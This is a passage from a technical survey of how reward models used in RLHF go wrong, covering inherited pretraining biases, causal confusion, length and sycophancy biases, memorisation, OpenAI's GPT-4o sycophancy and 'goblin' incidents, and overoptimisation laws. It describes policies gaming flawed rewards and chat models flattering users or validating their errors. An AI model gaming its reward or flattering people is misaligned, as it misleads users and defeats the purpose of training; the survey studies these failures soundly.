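Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was specific to one question. They combined three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word into 27 questions about the best thing, and wrote 27 matching questions about the worst. Scoring whole vocabularies on all 54 would have taken too much computing, so for these they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and for communion, meaning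 relationships with others ("family", "love").

When the question was about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random result from the group with the higher average is higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. This is a moderate tendency, smaller than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models had 2.3 agency words, but still had more communion words, at 3.7.

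The questions about the worst thing help test whether a model favours a word itself or the value it names. A model that favours the word "freedom" regardless of the question would rank it high as both the best and the worst thing, whereas one that treats freedom as good should rank it low as the worst thing. The differences in agency and communion reversed as expected. Results were less clear for the other dictionary, which covers five moral themes. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher as the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed as expected. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for certain words more than a judgement about values.

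### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the difference comes from the base models, it should appear in them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to agency and communion words as answers. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

They then searched the tokens that the two vocabularies share for the largest differences between the models. The plain ratio of the two probabilities is a poor guide, because it is often largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted the logarithm of the ratio by the average probability:

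½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the result is 0.48. If p is one in a trillion and q one in a hundred million, the log ratio is almost six times larger, but the result is practically zero. "Freedom" came out as the token that most distinguished Llama, at 0.50. At the other end was a Markdown symbol for bold type, followed by "Love" at −0.39. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

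The ten public reward models differed in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the same small Llama and Gemma models, used identical data and settings, and ran the exhaustive token search after every 1,000 training steps. With Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

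Christian and colleagues trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection to see whether more data would help. The number of pairs mattered more than their source. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than Stiennon and colleagues collected for Reddit summaries.

Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap to the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, even with the largest amount of data. Two public reward models called GRMs, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, GRM training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also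 preserve its leanings.

The controlled training is good evidence that the base model causes the difference, because little else varied. However, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen, so training all the weights might remove more of the difference. The difference plausibly persists because ordinary preference data seldom compares love with freedom, and the ranking from pretraining can survive where the labels don't determine one.

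How much this matters for a chat model is less certain, because its answers are rarely one word long. In the 2025 study, a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns, but neither study tested whether the difference carries over to a policy trained on these rewards. If it does, the KL penalty won't remove it. An optimised policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the exponentiated reward, so if the reference policy and the reward model come from the same base model, that model's leaning affects the result through both.

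### A theory of how the first layer finds a feature

These experiments show which features a reward model learns, but not how it learns them. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analysed a case simple enough for proofs. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a bell curve. The true reward depends only on one combination of them, u = θ · x, where θ is a hidden direction. The network has two layers and is trained on inputs paired with noisy numerical rewards y. The first layer has to turn some of its neurons towards θ, and the second has to learn how the reward varies with u.

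Finding θ is the hard part. With 1,000 inputs, a random neuron typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with the hidden direction, where 1 is perfect alignment. Training can improve this only if the rewards give some hint of which way to turn, and how strong the hint is depends on the shape of the reward. Suppose the reward is

r = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3.

The reward has two equal peaks, at u = 1.73 and u = −1.73, and falls on both sides of each. Because it is symmetric in u, it has no correlation with u. It also has no correlation with u², since the low rewards at large |u| cancel the high rewards at the peaks. The simplest statistic that reveals θ involves u⁴, and this signal is so faint that using it takes on the order of d³ samples, where d is the number of inputs, or about a billion samples for 1,000 inputs.

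Higuchi and colleagues weight each sample by exp(y/β₁), so that high-reward samples count for more. Most of the weight falls near the two peaks, where u² is about 3, compared with an average of 1 over all samples. The weighted samples are therefore more spread out along θ than along any other direction, which a neuron can detect from u² alone. The number of samples needed drops to the order of d, or about a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. Weighting gives no such gain for a reward that rises steadily with u, because the unweighted correlation already points in the right direction.

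If the temperature β₁ is too low, a few misleading samples with high rewards dominate the training. If it is very high, the weights are nearly equal and the weighting no longer helps. Higuchi and colleagues proved that a fixed temperature is enough however large d becomes, whereas an earlier analysis required a temperature that grew with d. Under their conditions, a constant fraction of the neurons then learns the hidden direction.

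With these neurons frozen, the second layer learns the reward curve, which then defines a policy at another temperature, β₂, that acts as the KL coefficient β. Lowering β₂ optimizes the policy more strongly for reward but also magnifies errors in the learned curve. For a reward with rounded peaks like these, halving β₂ multiplies one term in the upper bound on lost reward by about 3.4, and another factor can also grow, though the actual loss may be smaller than the bound. The bound is looser still if the sample weights come from an imperfect reward model instead of the true labels.

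The theory's assumptions are far from practice. It treats inputs as lists of independent bell-curve variables, which text is not, and has the reward depend on one feature, while SARM's score head reads 192 active features at a time. It also uses numerical rewards, which must be polynomials with a maximum, where most developers have preference pairs. Standard reward-model training doesn't weight examples by exponentiated reward, so the speed-up describes a possible training method more than an existing one. The advice most likely to carry over is to measure a reward model's errors on the outputs the optimised policy will produce. Higuchi and colleagues also suggest weighting gently while the features form and optimising harder afterwards, but they support this with proofs, not experiments on language models. The neurons in their theory start in random directions, whereas a reward model built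 on Llama or Gemma starts with features from pretraining, and those still influenced its scores after training on 77,000 preference pairs.

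## Misleading cues learned from preference data, from 2022

A reward model can learn a wrong preference from its labels as well as inherit one from its base model. Each label records which of two clips or answers a judge chose, but not why, so training strengthens any cue that correlates with the choices. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in every recording walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water correlates with success.

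Suppose the network computes

reward = w₁ × (at the goal) + w₂ × (water still),

where each feature is 1 or 0. If the two features always agree in the recordings, the predictions depend only on w₁ + w₂, so the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit the labels equally well. They also do equally well on held-out pairs, which come from the same recordings. But with the weights (0, 2), a policy can earn the full reward by standing still at the start. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

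A reward network can learn a misleading cue that matches the labels imperfectly. If the cue points to the preferred option in 95% of pairs, a network that uses nothing else is 95% accurate. Optimising a policy against this network then breaks the link between the cue and quality, because the policy can produce the cue without the quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies drift towards cues such as length and deference because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

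### High accuracy and failed tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the problem on simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. The researchers recorded an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A program then compared all 52,326 pairs among 324 recordings using the task's known reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The network's input included every measurement needed to work out the true reward.

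The table compares a policy trained on the learned reward (first number) with one trained on the true reward (second number).

| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

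In every task, the policy with the higher learned reward did worse. The problem was therefore in the reward model, since a failure of reinforcement learning would have left the learned reward low.

In Reacher, fast movement correlated slightly with high reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds outside the training data, where even a small weight produces a large reward. In Feeding, most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further back rather than closer to the mouth, so the policy moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

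Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, first by removing distractor features, which are measurements that don't affect the true reward, such as the joint angles and speeds in Reacher. Removing all of them greatly improved the Reacher policy, which did worse the more of them remained. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading cue was the spoon's position, which the task depends on.

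They also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to earlier events, one skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The policies did much worse, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

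The Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. In one version of Feeding, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards using EPIC, which ignores differences in shaping and scale. On the training data, the reward learned from the noisy labels was closer to the truth than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). It was further away on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.164 against 0.130), so choosing between the two rewards by their distance on the training data would have meant choosing the worse one.

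Hiding information from the reward model hurt performance even more. When the reward model couldn't observe the food in Feeding, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. The 97.3% is far above the 60% in the table, so results on this task depended heavily on the set-up.

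More data and larger networks didn't solve Itch Scratching, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added a ready-made feature for whether the robot had just scratched the spot. On Half-Cheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons. Causal confusion is therefore a greater risk when the true reward combines many measurements. Tien and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policies, so their results may overstate the problem for reward models that receive new labels during policy training.

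### Longer answers

In text, the best-known misleading cue is length. Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (automatically generated conversations). They grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

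| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Share of the reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 60% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63% | 0.67 | 27% |

The reward models exaggerated a small imbalance in the labels. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more often than chance, but the reward followed length closely, and the trained policy's answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking each training pair. The network learned little from most pairs, leaving the gap between the two scores near zero. Where the gap was large, the network mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when the label favored the shorter one.

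Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length, so training on length must also have changed the answers in other ways. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive writing.

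### Flattering answers

Sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth, is harder to measure than length. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

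Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually outscored the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers had chosen each flattering answer as the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model.

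Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of flattery, adopting the user's wrong answer and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning against the same model, however, repeating mistakes became more common, as did praising work that the user liked. When each conversation began with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the reward model consistently selected less flattering answers, so it could already recognise flattery to some extent.

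The flattery in preference labels depends on context. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data has to learn when agreement is appropriate, which is harder than learning to score all agreement lower.

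### Biases that persist in strong reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, and an older model built on DeBERTa. On school mathematics problems, they compared wrong answers with correct answers of ordinary length (171 words on average) and with correct answers padded to 477 words. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

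All five models also scored hedged answers too low, the opposite of the suspected problem with InstructGPT. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Writing style and the order in which an answer listed several options also affected the scores. Rewards had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with how typical a text was of certain language models, so style could account for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings.

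To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. An ideal model would agree with all the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones.

| Reward model | Agreed with a correct suggestion | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 96% | 24% |
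| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the representations of the padded answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and rescaled the result to a direction p of length 1. They then removed this direction from every representation before it reached the score head:

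h′ = h − (p · h) p.

For example, let p be (0.6, 0.8) and let the head's weights be (1, 0.5). A concise answer with representation (2, 1) scores 2.5. If padding the answer adds exactly p to its representation, the representation becomes (2.6, 1.8) and the score rises to 3.5. After the correction, both answers score 0.5.

The correction worked on length, hedging and, for some models, the order of options. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The average accuracy of the five models changed little, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But when the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

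Fein and colleagues found no such fix for flattery. Removing the direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses. A single direction can represent "agrees with the user", but the right reward also depends on whether the user is correct, much as the full cup in Bobu and colleagues' example is bad only above the laptop.

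### What reward models memorise

These tests measure biases in finished models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, instead measured what a reward model learns from each training pair. They defined a pair's counterfactual memorisation as

average P(correct choice) with the pair in the training data − average P(correct choice) without it.

If a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.6 without it, the result is 0.3. A high value means the model has to be trained on that pair to get it right. A value near zero can mean that the model can learn the same thing from other pairs or that it gets the pair wrong either way, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

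Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model, built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, on 25 subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from 5. They included or excluded all of a user's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes from that person's other choices. They used two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users and includes answers from 21 chat models. Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and the answers in each pair come from the same model. The researchers labelled every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and fitted a regression to find which features were associated with memorisation.

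The reward models memorised easy pairs most, those in which users strongly preferred one answer, even though general rules should be enough for such pairs and would leave the network's capacity for difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues link this memorisation to the Bradley–Terry loss, which training can reduce further by pushing apart the scores of a pair that the model already gets right. On PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each user's preference, which may explain part of the result. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength.

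On PRISM, the chat model that wrote an answer was another strong predictor. The reward models generally scored answers from more popular chat models higher, and had to memorise the cases where a user preferred the answer from a less popular one. In Community Alignment, they memorised pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, so Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the data were collected. Neither cue is likely to help with new chat models or a different group of users.

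On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on simple heuristics and tended to score the longer, more complex or more compliant answer higher. They had to memorise the pairs in which users preferred a short answer or a refusal. A reward model can thus score these exceptions correctly in its training data and still apply the heuristics to new answers, including those of a policy in training. Flattery contributed little overall, although the reward models did worse on unseen pairs in which only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question.

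These associations do not prove what causes memorisation, and five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates. The regression explained between 33% and 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity it predicted. A smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

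OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. The model did well in the company's other tests of behaviour and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a bias in the reward would also have made the trial results look better. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

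OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. The evidence doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

The second case began with ChatGPT's harmless habit of mentioning goblins, mostly in metaphors. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

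OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with these words. The fault was therefore widespread, though this figure doesn't measure how much higher the reward was. Mentioning the creatures was a shortcut for playfulness, and a policy could earn more reward by doing it more often.

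The faulty reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, so it doesn't by itself explain goblins elsewhere. During training, mentions of them rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that the habit carried over directly. The habit also spread through reused data, because developers often train later models on answers written by earlier ones. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

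Each route needed a separate fix, so OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI also gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to mention goblins.

### Changing the training data or the loss

Besides using defences such as ensembles and adversarial training, developers can try to remove a misleading cue from the preference data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, this removed the reward's positive correlation with length but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward gave shorter answers than the starting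 model, and its answers beat the standard policy's 57% of the time.

Another remedy was to add pairs in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, this reduced the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly. The policies still wrote longer answers than the starting model, and on RLCD they did worse than the standard policy.

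If the recordings already contain exceptions to the cue, choosing which ones people compare may be enough. Chen and colleagues select the recording whose ranking should reduce the network's uncertainty most, then have a person place it in an ordered list. One placement implies comparisons with everything else on the list. In a grid world where still water was the misleading cue and the agent had to avoid lava, the average true reward rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Their method had the highest average on five of six tasks, but the statistical evidence is weak because each task had only five runs. The method also relies on people rarely making mistakes, because one wrong placement creates many wrong labels.

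*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss and leaves the preference data as it is. Before training, a program uses fixed rules to make variants of each preferred answer, changing its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but not its content. During training, the method repeatedly measures how much these edits change the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 above the rejected one, but only 0.7 above it without its formatting. The change of 0.5 lowers the pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss from 1 to 0.5. If an edit makes the preferred answer score below the rejected one, an extra penalty lowers the weight further, but never below 0.1. Pairs whose score gap depends mainly on style therefore have less influence on training.

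The weights need to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench Hard fell from 41.3% to 38.5%, because an untrained reward model has not yet developed the shortcuts that the test is supposed to find. Repeated updates instead raised its accuracy to 50.0%, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Style had misled the smaller model into scoring below the 50% expected from guessing, and the updates only brought it up to that level.

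Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the new rewards, so it is unclear whether the gains would persist under optimisation. Their rules also can't easily produce a version of an answer that differs only in flattery, because agreeing with the user is usually part of the content. Peng and colleagues' WildReward, which is the same size and also built on Qwen3, scored about 15 points higher on this benchmark, so better labels may matter more than new weights. However, WildReward used a different loss as well as different data.

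## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation, from 2022

Stiennon and colleagues saw overoptimisation in 2020, when their summaries got worse as the reward model's scores kept rising. Measuring the full curve of true quality against optimisation with human judges is expensive, because each point needs new labels for the answers of a differently optimised policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

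### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues treated the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer that it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.
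3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. Their scores are the proxy rewards.
4. The researchers optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both rewards along the way.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept rising, but the pattern is less regular for single prompts. The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

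| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R then follows

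R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In these two formulas, β is a constant fitted to the measurements, not the strength of the KL penalty, which elsewhere has the same letter. A larger α means a steeper climb, and a larger β an earlier fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n law gives these values:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
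| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Keeping the best of 22,000 answers would be no better than keeping the best of 6.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still fitted. The reinforcement-learning law is flawed at d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried predicted the later part of the curve less well.

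Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n before the gold reward peaked and then fell. Best-of-n only selects among answers from the starting policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and some of those changes affect neither reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

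For the gold reward to fall, its relation to the proxy reward must change as the answers become more extreme. Noise in the proxy isn't enough by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Choosing an answer whose proxy reward is 2 above average then yields a gold reward that is 1 above average, on average, because the other half of the excess comes from noise. More selection would still raise the gold reward. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mostly from a change in the relation, as the policy moved to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) records an extreme case, in which a policy exploited inflated scores for apologies until training collapsed.

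### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave a higher peak in true quality. For both methods, the fitted β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline in true quality.

More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

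A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A more capable policy might have been expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold reward at that divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

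Their law can also be used to roughly estimate the benefit of fresh labels, which Ibarz and colleagues found important in Atari games. If developers split a run into k equal stretches and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by β × d × log k. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and four stretches, the rise is about 1.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test.

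### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose 89.9% of a policy's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 0; 10% are good, with a true reward of 1; and 0.1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers perfectly but gives the bad ones a 2. Its average error is only 0.003, and only about one in 500 random pairs of answers includes a bad one, so it would do extremely well on a held-out test.

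The table applies the exact solution for training under a KL penalty, with β again as the penalty strength.

| Penalty β | Good answers | Bad answers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 58% | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

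The true reward rises and then falls, as in the experiments, although the reward model is the same in every row. The share of good answers grows at first because there are a hundred times as many of them as bad ones. But the share of bad answers grows faster, and they eventually displace all the others.

Fluri and colleagues are the usual reference for the general point. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy.

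What matters besides the error is how well the data cover the answers that optimisation will favour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved that, in terms of the penalised objective,

regret ≤ C × V / (2β).

V is the variance of the reward model's error on the answers used to check it. C is a coverage factor, the largest ratio between an answer's probability after optimisation and its probability in those data. Strictly, C is the largest such ratio when optimising for any reward on the straight line between the learned reward and the true one. In the example, V is 0.009. At β = 0.2 the bad answers have become 583 times as common, so the bound is about 13, while the actual regret is 1.6. The bound is loose, but it shows the danger of C being enormous even when V is tiny.

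The bound also shows that a small enough error guarantees a small regret if the data include every possible answer, the rewards are bounded and the penalty is fixed, because C is then limited. But no fixed average error, however small, is enough to guarantee this in every case. If the bad answers are rare enough and their scores inflated enough, the optimised policy will mostly produce them, whatever the penalty strength. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of the same type, with the error measured after subtracting each prompt's average reward.

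Errors in scoring the best answers do the most harm. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed reward models that give the right overall spread of scores but rank some answers wrongly. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the optimised policy's probability, so mistakes among the worst answers hardly matter. But if the reward model reverses the order of the best half, strong optimisation leads to a middling answer, which beats the starting policy only half the time. A reward model that ranks the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence.

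Whether a limit on the KL divergence can contain such errors depends on how often huge ones occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when errors have a "heavy tail", meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, a policy can earn any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and without improving at all. They named this failure after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, suppose the reward model overrates answers by 1,000 or more with a probability of one in a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average proxy reward by about 1 but moves less than 0.01 nats from the starting policy, and the rest of its answers can be exactly as they were.

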